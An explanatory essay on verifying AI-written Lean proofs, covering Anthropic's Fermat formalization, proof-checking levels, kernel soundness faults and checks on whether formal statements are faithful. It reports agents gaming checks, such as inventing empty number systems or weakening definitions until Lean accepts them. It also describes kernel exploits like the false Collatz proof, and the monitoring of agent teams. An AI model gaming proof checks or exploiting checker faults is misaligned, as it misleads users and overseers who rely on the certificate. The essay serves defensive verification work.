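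In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he recalls telling Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about its work until he saw the code compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled there, and comparator accepted it. Anyone can download the code and repeat the test, but few people have a computer that can run it. A proof of this size is "easy to check" only in the sense that checking it takes no mathematical skill.

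The sandbox points to a risk that the proof's certificate doesn't cover. The kernel can establish that a proof is correct, but it doesn't protect the computer that compiles the files from other harm they might do.

### Buzzard's assessment and the future of his project

Buzzard called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in Anthropic's announcement and congratulated the company on his blog. He also thought it added essentially nothing to what mathematicians know about Fermat's Last Theorem. He was already 99.9% sure the proof was correct, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he could tell, the formal version faithfully followed the early literature.

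Buzzard was excited by what the machine-written proof implied for other work. If agents can formalize thousands of pages of existing mathematics in eleven days, they should soon be able to check new research as it appears, which would make refereeing papers much less painful. He has long worried about parts of the Langlands program, the field of number theory that Wiles's proof belongs to, where some papers rely on results that are merely "known to the experts". He expects machines to show exactly what such papers assume and which arguments are incomplete. A formal proof could change what mathematicians believe in these areas, which it could not do for Fermat's Last Theorem.

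Buzzard's project continues. He had promised the EPSRC only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and he acknowledges that Anthropic's proof goes much further. But he had also promised to add fundamental objects from modern number theory to Mathlib, which he is still doing, and to create an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. He doubted that Anthropic would do this, since the company had formalized an older proof and would probably consider its job done. In October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) repeated in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that he had no intention of stopping, and added that Anthropic's code, though impressive, probably had little ongoing value.

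The promises are therefore unchanged, but the reduction to the 1980s has lost most of its value as a certificate. It formally states that if these older results hold, then Fermat's Last Theorem holds. Now that a full proof exists, anyone could prove this statement in one line by citing that proof and ignoring the older results, and the kernel would accept it. Buzzard's group can still contribute a particular proof that people can read and definitions they can reuse, but the kernel doesn't check for readability or reusability.

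### A thousand agents in November

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second Anthropic run that reproduced the proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher to steer it. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, finished in 28.7 hours. They used about a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

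The agents worked with ordinary programming tools. Each had its own copy of the project and submitted finished work to a shared version, where an automatic grader checked it. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The lead had instructions to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the system sent it 19 reminders of the time remaining. Anthropic gave each agent a separate virtual machine because, in earlier tests, more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one computer had exhausted the computer's resources and had to be stopped or restarted.

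These agents had much more help with the mathematics than the first team, which started from a single line. Anthropic gave them 60 formal statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), along with the definitions these statements use, 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved, and a one-sentence sketch of the route. They therefore started with the upper part of the dependency graph. They still had to break down the proofs that connect the milestones, which is a great deal of work, but they never had to choose the milestones or find out that one of them was false.

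This makes it hard to say how much of the saving came from the newer model. The starting material helped, and the shared version of the project may have helped too, since agents could use each other's lemmas directly instead of proving them again in separate files. The run does show that agents can finish a proof of this size without Prove2Me if they have a good set of formal milestones and some other way to share their work. DAPLab's claim that the platform made the first proof possible may be true of the August agents, which had to build the graph as they went.

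Anthropic also supervised the agents themselves. None had internet access. A classifier screened every command and file edit for unacceptable actions before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. An oracle that outputs only proofs would need few of these precautions, but these agents spent more than a day running programs, editing files and messaging one another, none of which the kernel checks.

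## What must be trusted when Lean accepts a proof

After the Fermat agents finished, Anthropic's team rebuilt the whole proof, restricted its axioms and ran two more checking programs. Lean's accepting the theorem once would not have been enough, because its everyday check can pass a file that contains an unfinished or faked proof. The Lean Language Reference describes four levels of checking, and the level a user needs depends on who wrote the proof.

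### Honest and malicious proofs

The manual calls a proof honest if its author is trying to produce a valid one. Honest authors make mistakes, and their tactics may have bugs, but they don't write code solely to bypass Lean's checks. A malicious proof contains code meant to mislead the user, exploit faults in Lean or damage the computer. Unreviewed AI-written proofs belong to this class.

Lean's manual recommends the strictest check for proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and "unaligned AI", where the author may gain from acceptance whether or not the proof is valid. The check makes sense even if an AI system is not trying to deceive anyone. Suppose the kernel has a fault that only a very strange piece of code would trigger. A mathematician will almost certainly never write that code by accident, but an AI prover that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever Lean accepts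 might, and a user who hasn't read the code would not know.

### Four levels of checking

| Check | What goes in | What it rules out | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The open file and its imports | Gaps in this one proof, honest bugs in tactics | The imported libraries and any axioms in them |
| List of axioms | The theorem's name | Gaps and extra axioms anywhere in the proof's dependencies | Lean's own record of what the kernel accepted |
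| Replay through the kernel | The compiled files | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | The structure of those files, and the computer that built them |
| Comparator with several kernels | A trusted statement and an untrusted proof | Deliberate cheating, and faults that only some of the kernels have | The statement, Lean's logic, comparator itself, the sandbox, and the absence of a fault common to all the kernels |

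The editor shows a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The theorem `nine_is_odd` would get this mark even if the lemma it relies on, `odd_square`, were still a `sorry`, because the mark covers only the theorem's own proof. `#print axioms` would show that the theorem depends on a `sorry`. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who think they have proved something, adds a more basic test: whether building the project compiles the file with the main theorem. A project can build without errors because it leaves that file out.

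The list of axioms is only as reliable as Lean's record of accepted theorems. A tactic can perform any action, including writing a theorem into the record without sending it to the kernel. A bug in how Lean processes several proofs at once could do the same by accident. To catch such cases, lean4checker reads the compiled files and sends the theorems through the kernel again. It assumes the files have the right structure, so it offers little protection against a deliberately corrupted file.

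Comparator is for users who don't trust the author at all. The Lean developers built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The user writes a challenge file that contains the formal statement with `sorry` as its proof, and the untrusted party supplies a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. According to the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the program then takes four steps:

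1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports their definitions, statements and proofs as data.
2. It confirms that the statement in the solution, including every definition behind it, is the same as in the challenge.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the exported proof through the official kernel and any other kernels the user has chosen.

If the challenge asked for a proof of `odd 4`, someone could cheat by redefining `odd` to make the statement provable. The theorem would look right in the editor, but comparator would reject it because its definition of `odd` differs from the challenge's.

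Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge might ask for a statement and a proof that it is equivalent to a conjecture. The challenge's author wants the statement to be "true" or "false", but a solver could fill in the conjecture itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator would accept this, so the documentation requires another check, possibly by a person, of every filled-in definition.

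### Why the build needs a sandbox

Buzzard put Anthropic's code in a sandbox because building a Lean project runs the tactics in it, and a tactic can delete files even if every proof is valid. A tactic could also tamper with Lean itself, and then no check run on that computer could be trusted.

Comparator's sandbox lets the build write to the project's build directory and little else. The final checks run outside the sandbox on the exported data, which contains no programs. This protection requires that the user has not previously compiled the solution on the same machine, because the solution could have rewritten the challenge file then.

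The sandbox is software too, and it depends on the operating system. In July 2026 the documentation described an extra setting to guard against a known weakness in the sandbox. So a user who runs comparator on an AI system's work relies on the sandbox as well as the kernel, and the years spent keeping the kernel simple don't make the sandbox safer.

### Calculations by compiled code

Some proofs contain long calculations, such as checking that a very large number is prime. The kernel can do these by working through the definitions step by step, but that is slow. Lean can also compile the calculation into machine code and run it. The kernel can't check such a run, so Lean adds the answer as an axiom.

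When a proof relies on a calculation run in compiled code, the user has to trust Lean's compiler. Compiled code also uses faster replacements for many library functions, and the user has to trust that each replacement gives the same results as the mathematical definition. Since version 4.29, Lean has created a separate axiom for each such calculation. Comparator's additional kernels can't check the results because they don't have access to the compiler.

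*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes what happens when a function's compiled version disagrees with its definition. While testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6, the company's researchers found a function for handling text whose compiled version could give a different answer from its definition. They used the resulting contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The editor showed blue check marks, but the list of axioms contained a fourth entry for the compiled calculation, so anyone who ran `#print axioms` would have seen that something was wrong. The Lean developers merged a fix for the more dangerous half of the problem about three hours after the report, and for the rest five days after it.

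### Lean's logic

All four levels assume that Lean's axioms and rules don't contradict one another. Most mathematicians use a set theory called ZFC as their foundation. Lean uses a type theory, in which every object has a type, such as "natural number", and an expression that combines types wrongly is an error. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reassures readers used to set theory by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate each kind of theory into the other. The translation into set theory needs extra axioms asserting that inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove there are any.

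Werner and later Mario Carneiro established that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) goes further and proves that the two systems have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a statement, so anyone who accepts this set theory has no separate reason to doubt Lean's logic there. The trouble in 2026 came from mistakes in the kernel's code.

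### The kernel faults of July and August 2026

A soundness fault lets a proof checker accept a false statement. On 22 July 2026 the Lean developers released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious tactic could use the fault to make the kernel accept anything, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a tactic could already get false statements accepted in cruder ways. The fault didn't affect comparator, which runs tactics and the kernel in separate processes.

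Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had found a counterexample. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both the official kernel and nanoda, the independent checker that Anthropic later used for Fermat's Last Theorem.

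The proof was invalid. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. Lean's notes for that release (2026) warn that the fault could affect comparator too.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how two separately written proof checkers, Lean's official kernel and nanoda, accepted the same false proof. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Nanoda checked that part but had an unrelated fault, and the false proof relied on both. Nanoda's fault had already been fixed, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and didn't include the fix.

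A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's fault because its code for these definitions closely follows the kernel's. Carneiro (2024) had introduced it in *Lean4Lean* as the first complete alternative checker for the current generation of Lean, and had begun to prove that it works correctly. His proof had not yet reached that part of the code, and De Moura thought that finishing the proof would have exposed the fault.

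Kumar believed it was a coincidence that the proof appeared so soon after someone reported the nanoda fault, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that the two came close together because models strong enough to find such faults had just become available.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several other programming mistakes, which the developers fixed in the release of 10 August. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list one of these as a soundness fault that could have affected comparator when it ran without nanoda. Nanoda caught all the faults Selsam found. A release on 21 August repaired the kernel further, and Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), from mid-September, report three more soundness faults uncovered by adversarial testing with AI.

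De Moura's postmortem, dated 1 August, concluded that the Collatz fault was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. He argued that independent checking still worked, since the false proof had needed a different fault in each of two programs, but that users had to keep both up to date. He also rejected a proposal to restrict what tactics can do. An attacker could avoid any restriction by writing the compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input without help from the rest of Lean. The online version of comparator began to run nanoda by default.

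### Several kernels against a capable attacker

Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, the independent checker nanoda also missed the error. Paulson compares storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

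Paulson blames soundness faults on the size of the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new kinds of data, while systems such as HOL Light construct these from a few basic axioms. That takes much more work, but the work happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it can't make a false theorem pass. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness faults too, though he thinks it has had far fewer than some other systems.

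The postmortem, published two days after his article, weakens his case against second checkers, because nanoda caught every fault that Selsam found. But researchers had gone looking for these faults, so there was still no example of nanoda catching a serious attempt to pass off a false theorem. His complaint about the kernel's size holds up better, because the Collatz fault was in a part that other systems keep outside the kernel, and the Lean developers are now working on simpler kernels.

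A second kernel protects better against accidents than against attackers. If two kernels each wrongly accept one bad proof in a million, and their faults are unrelated, both will accept only about one in a trillion. That estimate doesn't apply to an attacker, who can look for a fault in each kernel and write one proof that uses both, as the Collatz "disproof" did. Lean's slides from June 2026 had presented disagreement between kernels as a way to expose faults that neither would catch alone, but a proof designed in this way produces no disagreement. A second kernel still makes an attack harder, because the versions the user runs must contain both faults. It helps much less if its code follows the first kernel's.

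AI systems have become good at finding these faults, but that doesn't mean they will exploit one when asked only for a proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* having seen no agent try this without an explicit request, only "publicity stunts" made to look that way. Agents do take shortcuts. LeanMarathon's agents, for example, invented empty number systems to get past a missing theory, which required no fault in the kernel. An agent that is allowed to write its own definitions can cheat more easily through them than by exploiting a kernel fault.

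AI has also helped to build better checkers. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a kernel called con-leche and a proof that it is consistent. For any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts, the proof constructs a set-theoretic structure in which they all hold. A contradiction can't hold in any structure, so con-leche can't accept one if the set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes that would let the kernel accept a contradiction, including the kind behind the Collatz fault.

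The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the new kernel's guarantee still depends partly on the old one. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code. To reduce the risk from compiler faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler fault would now go unnoticed only if it appeared in two unrelated compilers. In October, De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, checks a project with the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. The command builds and exports the project in a sandbox unless the user adds the option `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`.

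AI-assisted searches will probably keep finding faults in the checkers that lack such proofs. But anyone who keeps a formal proof's exported file can recheck it with every later kernel, so if a fault discovered next year let a false theorem through this year, rechecking can still expose it.

### What checking costs

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 5 hours and 52 minutes to build on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory, and it was too large for Buzzard's own computer. Building it takes far less work than finding the proof, but far more than checking a factorisation.

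Much of the time a build takes is spent running tactics, and someone who starts from an exported proof can skip that step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about a function that governs how the primes are distributed. Within hours, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run most of the available checks on it with the help of Claude Code, a programming agent. The project has 175,187 files, and its exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Nanoda accepted the export in just under 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. The official kernel, which uses only one thread, was still checking the export when Sutherland updated the page that evening, although it had already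 accepted the compiled files one by one.

Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check without building the proof, and so without running any of its tactics.

Lean4lean reached its default limit on the number of steps in five of the files, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The version of con-leche that came with Lean returned no verdict because it didn't support one of the data types in the proof, but a newer version accepted the proof. A user who ran only the standard tools might have taken the missing verdict as a sign that the proof was wrong.

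Checking is getting faster. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds on eight threads. But AI systems are writing longer proofs. One project on a problem in information theory already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura expects the current method, which exports a whole project and checks it from the start, to fail at that size. His group is working on more compact files and on checkers that examine only what has changed.

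Somebody also has to run the checks. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard reported on Xena a month later that nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on many of them, though he had no reason to think that any would fail.

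## What a formal statement of the goal buys, and how it can go wrong

The first of Buzzard's tests for AI-generated Lean code is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, which no proof checker can verify.

To know what a finished project has proved, people need to read only its top-level statement and the definitions behind it (its "audit surface"), no matter who wrote the rest.

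A badly chosen definition deeper in the proof can't change what the finished proof establishes. Suppose the goal is `odd (3 * 3)`, with the correct definition n = 2k + 1, and an AI agent defines "oddish" numbers as those of the form n = 2k. However many theorems the agent proves about oddish numbers, it still has to show that 9 = 2k + 1 for some k, because the goal uses the correct definition. The oddish theorems may be wasted work, but using them doesn't make the proof invalid. This is why Prove2Me lets agents add any number of unreviewed lemmas. As Chen and colleagues explain, users trust the kernel's acceptance of statements that people have audited, and don't have to trust how the agents divided the proof.

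The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. Alpöge released it as Lean code, without a paper to explain it. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), a written version would be about 60,000 pages long. A day after the release, the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. They can't have read that much in a day, and they didn't have to. The hypothesis itself is short: every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½.

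### Two versions of Fermat's Last Theorem

Short statements can be wrong too. Buzzard gives an example on the Xena blog. It appears below under a new name, followed by a corrected version.

```lean
def FermatWrong : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

def FermatRight : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and each arrow means "if … then". The first version looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean compiles both definitions because it only requires a statement to be well formed, not true. Someone would notice the mistake when they tried to prove the first version and couldn't.

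A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose someone adds the condition a > c to the second version. Then aⁿ is already larger than cⁿ, so the equation can't hold, and the theorem has a very short proof. The kernel would accept it, and a careless reader might think that somebody had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) cites several audits that found missing or added assumptions in formal statements that compile.

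*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) tells these cases apart by checking whether the formal statement implies the textbook's statement and whether the textbook's statement implies the formal one. If both implications hold, the formal statement is faithful. If only the first holds, the formal statement is stronger, which is acceptable because a proof of it also proves the textbook's version. If the first fails, a proof of the formal statement doesn't establish what the textbook states. Buzzard's false version implies Fermat's Last Theorem but is too strong to be true. The version with a > c doesn't imply the theorem.

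### How much there is to read

The correct Fermat statement uses only whole numbers, powers and a few symbols of logic. Lean and Mathlib define all of these, and thousands of other theorems rely on them, so someone would probably have noticed a mistake in the definitions. Hales says Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions, and Buzzard trusts the library because human experts check it carefully. A statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions can therefore have a small audit surface even if its subject is advanced.

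Many theorems need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalized one such theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as the primes are of whole numbers. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

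Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups. Axiom's statement uses the definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, and the file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library. Buzzard estimates that around 5,600 of those lines hold the relevant definitions. A reader can skip the rest, but 5,600 lines would still fill more than a hundred printed pages. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

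The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs even more. A statement proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures relied on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, which doesn't yet define some of the objects in the conjecture. Reading those lines once, at a minute each, would take about a month of working days before anyone started on the proof.

### Whether a proof is evidence for its own statement

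Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's formal statement of the classification is that Axiom's code proves it. This is a good argument against one kind of mistake, although it sounds circular.

A much smaller classification, that every prime below 10 is 2, 3, 5 or 7, shows why. If someone types 9 instead of 7, the statement becomes false and can't be proved, because the prime 7 is missing from the list. Likewise, if a slip in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, produced some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The definitions are so intricate that most accidental slips would probably have this effect, so a proof makes such slips very unlikely.

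Requiring a proof rules out false statements, but not ones that are too weak. If someone adds 9 to the list and keeps 7, the statement is still true, because every prime below 10 is still on the list. It also stays true if "7" is replaced by "an odd number", but then it conveys almost nothing. Similarly, if one family in the formal classification were defined so loosely that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless.

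It therefore matters who wrote the definitions, and when. A person's random slip in a precise statement usually makes it false. But an AI prover that can edit the definitions and keeps trying until Lean accepts something tends to end up with statements that are easy to prove, as LeanMarathon's agents did with their empty number systems. Buzzard's argument is much stronger if the statement was final before the proving began.

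If the formal proof needs the same deep lemmas that mathematicians needed, the statement probably isn't trivially weak. Tao noticed the misstated Erdős problem in the prime number theorem project because its proof used none of the lemmas meant for it.

The Hodge conjecture has no known proof, so none of this evidence is available. A mistake in the 10,000 lines could remain until an AI system produces a supposed solution that actually proves or disproves a different statement.

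Researchers can find some weak statements automatically by checking whether Lean accepts two different answers to a problem that has only one. For example, if a problem asks which positive number has the square 4, and the formal version leaves out "positive", Lean will accept proofs for both 2 and −2. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes 225 such statements, which the researchers gave to two AI judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash called 188 of them unfaithful, and a GPT model called 207 unfaithful. Both judged the same 17 to be faithful, but reversed their verdicts on all 17 when the researchers pointed out that the problem had only one answer and Lean accepted two. The question was leading, so the judges might have changed their answers even if the objection had been wrong. But the objection was sound, since a faithful version of a problem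 with one answer can't have two provable answers. The test is less useful for research theorems, which seldom ask for a single value.

### How often statements and papers disagree

OpenAI's release of October 2026 is the largest collection of AI-written research with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of some 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the Lean files don't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, with no restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result but not the conjecture. A commenter on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which links topology and category theory, also fails to state the paper's main theorem.

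The 38 cases show that a paper released with Lean code can have much less of its content formalized than readers assume. They aren't failed translations, and they don't suggest that the papers are wrong. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

Chen and colleagues cite a more pessimistic estimate, that only about 43% of proved formal statements are faithful. It comes from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different question, whether Lean can help to choose among a model's answers to school mathematics problems. A small language model attempted each of 378 short-answer problems 32 times, and another small model translated the most frequent answers into Lean. Lean proved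 at least one of the translated statements for only 28% of the problems.

Many of the 314 proved statements were true but did not express the problem they were meant to formalize. For a problem with the answer 129, one statement was that there is a number n greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true whatever the problem was. Others had the form X = X. An automatic check classed about 74% as true and non-trivial. One person then examined 45 examples of different types. All six of the plain arithmetic identities were faithful to their problems, but none of the six statements about matters like divisors or existence was. Weighting the results by how common each type was gave an estimate of 43% faithful overall.

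Those two types make up almost three quarters of the proved statements, so a dozen judgments by one person largely determine the estimate. Bourigault and colleagues call the audit diagnostic and warn that their results may not hold for other systems. The figure is a good reason not to confuse "proved" with "relevant", but it is weak evidence of how often agents in late 2026 misstate research theorems.

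*Paper2Lean* (2026) gives a more relevant number. Its agents formalized 20 research papers on optimization, and an audit found that 473 of the 494 formalized items, nearly 96%, were faithful before any corrections. The researchers repaired the other 21, about one per paper. A mistake in formalizing the main theorem can make the whole certificate irrelevant, though one in a minor lemma may do no harm.

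AI judges can't yet replace the human auditors. In tests for *ProofPatch* (2026), a language model correctly judged 84.5% of roughly 1,500 statements. It flagged 78 of the 143 graduate-level statements, but only 40 of those flags were justified. *ProofPatch* also used Lean to search for proofs that a statement was false or that its assumptions contradicted one another. This search flagged only eight of the graduate-level statements, but seven of those flags were justified. The language model can still help people decide what to read first, though a statement that passes isn't necessarily right.

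### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A paper and its Lean code can also prove the same main theorem in different ways. Martin Vechev, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, told Cole (*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, 2026) that his group had found inconsistencies in work from OpenAI, Axiom Math and others. In several cases the paper and the code used different methods. The best-documented example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which shows that the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down after a finite time.

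OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean formalization. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is correct, because the code isn't a translation of that proof.

A valid Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that the written proof it was based on is correct. For example, let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty written proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. Three researchers gave this proof to ChatGPT and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

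In the Navier–Stokes work they found two differences by comparing the texts, with some help from an AI model.

One lemma in the paper concerns an equation in which a known function F determines an unknown one. The paper bounds the unknown function and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires the first m + 5. The difference arises because the two proofs add up different infinite series.

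Another step in the paper bounds an effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The paper's bound depends on how large the velocity is. The bound in the Lean code also depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place, and its proof uses a different argument. The two bounds are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues expect to find similar differences in OpenAI's companion result on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They aren't surprised. An AI system that formalizes a proof typically revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't require the code to follow the original argument. If the written argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by finding a different argument.

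They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do that in every case. But this limit applies to methods that must work for every possible text. People can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as the three researchers did.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The dispute is about the paper, and there they have a good point. A mathematician who wants to use the estimate with m + 4 derivatives in other work has only the written argument for it, because Lean has checked a weaker version. Readers who want to learn the method from the paper can't rely on the Lean check either, so the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

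De Moura is less worried. Cole reports that he considers mistakes in stating a problem serious, but differences in how a proof is argued less so if the solution still holds. Some commenters on Fortnow's post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* had similar priorities. One, after talking to better-informed people, thought a wrongly coded problem statement was more likely to cause trouble than a bug in Lean, and presumed that somebody had by then checked the Navier–Stokes statement carefully.

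De Moura's answer is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But in a project divided into lemmas, the critics' point matters whenever people want to use a lemma by itself, because the certificate for the final theorem doesn't certify the English description of each lemma.

### Auditing a small core

Since people can't read everything, most remedies try to make the part they must read small and easy to understand.

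On Prove2Me, a mission's core consists of the goal, its definitions and the milestones. The captain's AI agent can draft the formal statements, but the captain has to confirm each one with a separate click. The weak point is that a captain can click without reading. Mistakes are easy to fix until publication, when the drafts become permanent. A moderator then reviews the mission before it opens. The meaning of the final theorem depends only on the goal and its definitions, but checking the milestones too prevents wasted work and lets people rely on those lemmas separately.

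Many mathematicians can't read Lean fluently, so Prove2Me also has a step called read-back. A second AI agent receives the Lean statement and its definitions, but not the paper they came from, and translates them into ordinary mathematics. The captain then compares this translation with the paper's statement.

Chen and colleagues show a read-back from a mission on a problem by Erdős about writing n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) as a product of distinct numbers larger than n. For n = 5, for example, 5! = 120 = 10 × 12. If M is the largest number allowed, here 12, the formal statement is that two conditions are equivalent:

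- some set of distinct numbers from n + 1 to M has the product n!;
- some set of distinct numbers from n + 1 to M has the product M!/(n!)².

In the example, the first set is {10, 12}. The numbers left over, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11, multiply to 33,264, which is 12!/(5!)². A mathematician would naturally think of the second set as whatever the first leaves over. The read-back showed that the Lean statement doesn't require this, and that it includes the case n = 0. Neither point makes the statement false, but the captain has to decide whether they matter, and might easily have missed them in the code.

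The second agent doesn't see the paper because it might otherwise describe what the code is supposed to mean. In Theo, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues go further and remove the comments from AI-written code before their judges see it, since a comment might persuade a judge that faulty code is right. The need for independence is easy to overlook. In one collection of textbook formalizations examined in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, the same system produced both the English description and the Lean code for 1,834 of 1,864 items, so comparing the two mainly tested whether the system was self-consistent.

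A read-back can also be wrong, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, so somebody has to check the translation. Their objection is strongest for a whole proof. For a single statement, the comparison is short enough for a person to do carefully. *M2F* (2026), which describes another system for formalizing textbooks and papers, uses AI reviewers only to sort statements. A statement counts as faithful only after a human expert has compared it with the source, because AI reviewers may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it.

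The author of a paper is often the best person to do this. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system that shows each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper, and marks any that the paper leaves unstated. The author can then check the statement line by line without reading the proof. An added condition like a > c would stand out because nothing in the paper would match it. When the researchers tried the system on their own paper on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two minor ones, which were errors in the paper itself and could not be repaired.

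Other tools make it harder to confuse a complete proof with a faithful statement. For each definition and theorem in a paper, LeanTrail, the subject of *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), uses a language model to judge whether a Lean statement matches it and an ordinary program to determine whether the Lean proof is complete. It reports the two results separately. Such a report on Lech's conjecture would show a finished proof but no match for the main theorem.

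Vechev's group has built HumanLean, a tool that aims to produce formalizations experts can read. Human reviewers found no mismatches in a test on nine papers. De Moura doubts that another AI tool is the solution. Vechev replies, in effect, that there are already too few experts to check all the AI-written mathematics, and that code no person wrote is very hard to read. Nine papers are too few to show whether the tool would work at that scale.

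The strongest remedy is to derive a trusted library's statement of the goal from the project's formal version, as the Fermat team did with Mathlib's statement. This requires almost no new reading, but it works only if a trusted library already contains that statement.

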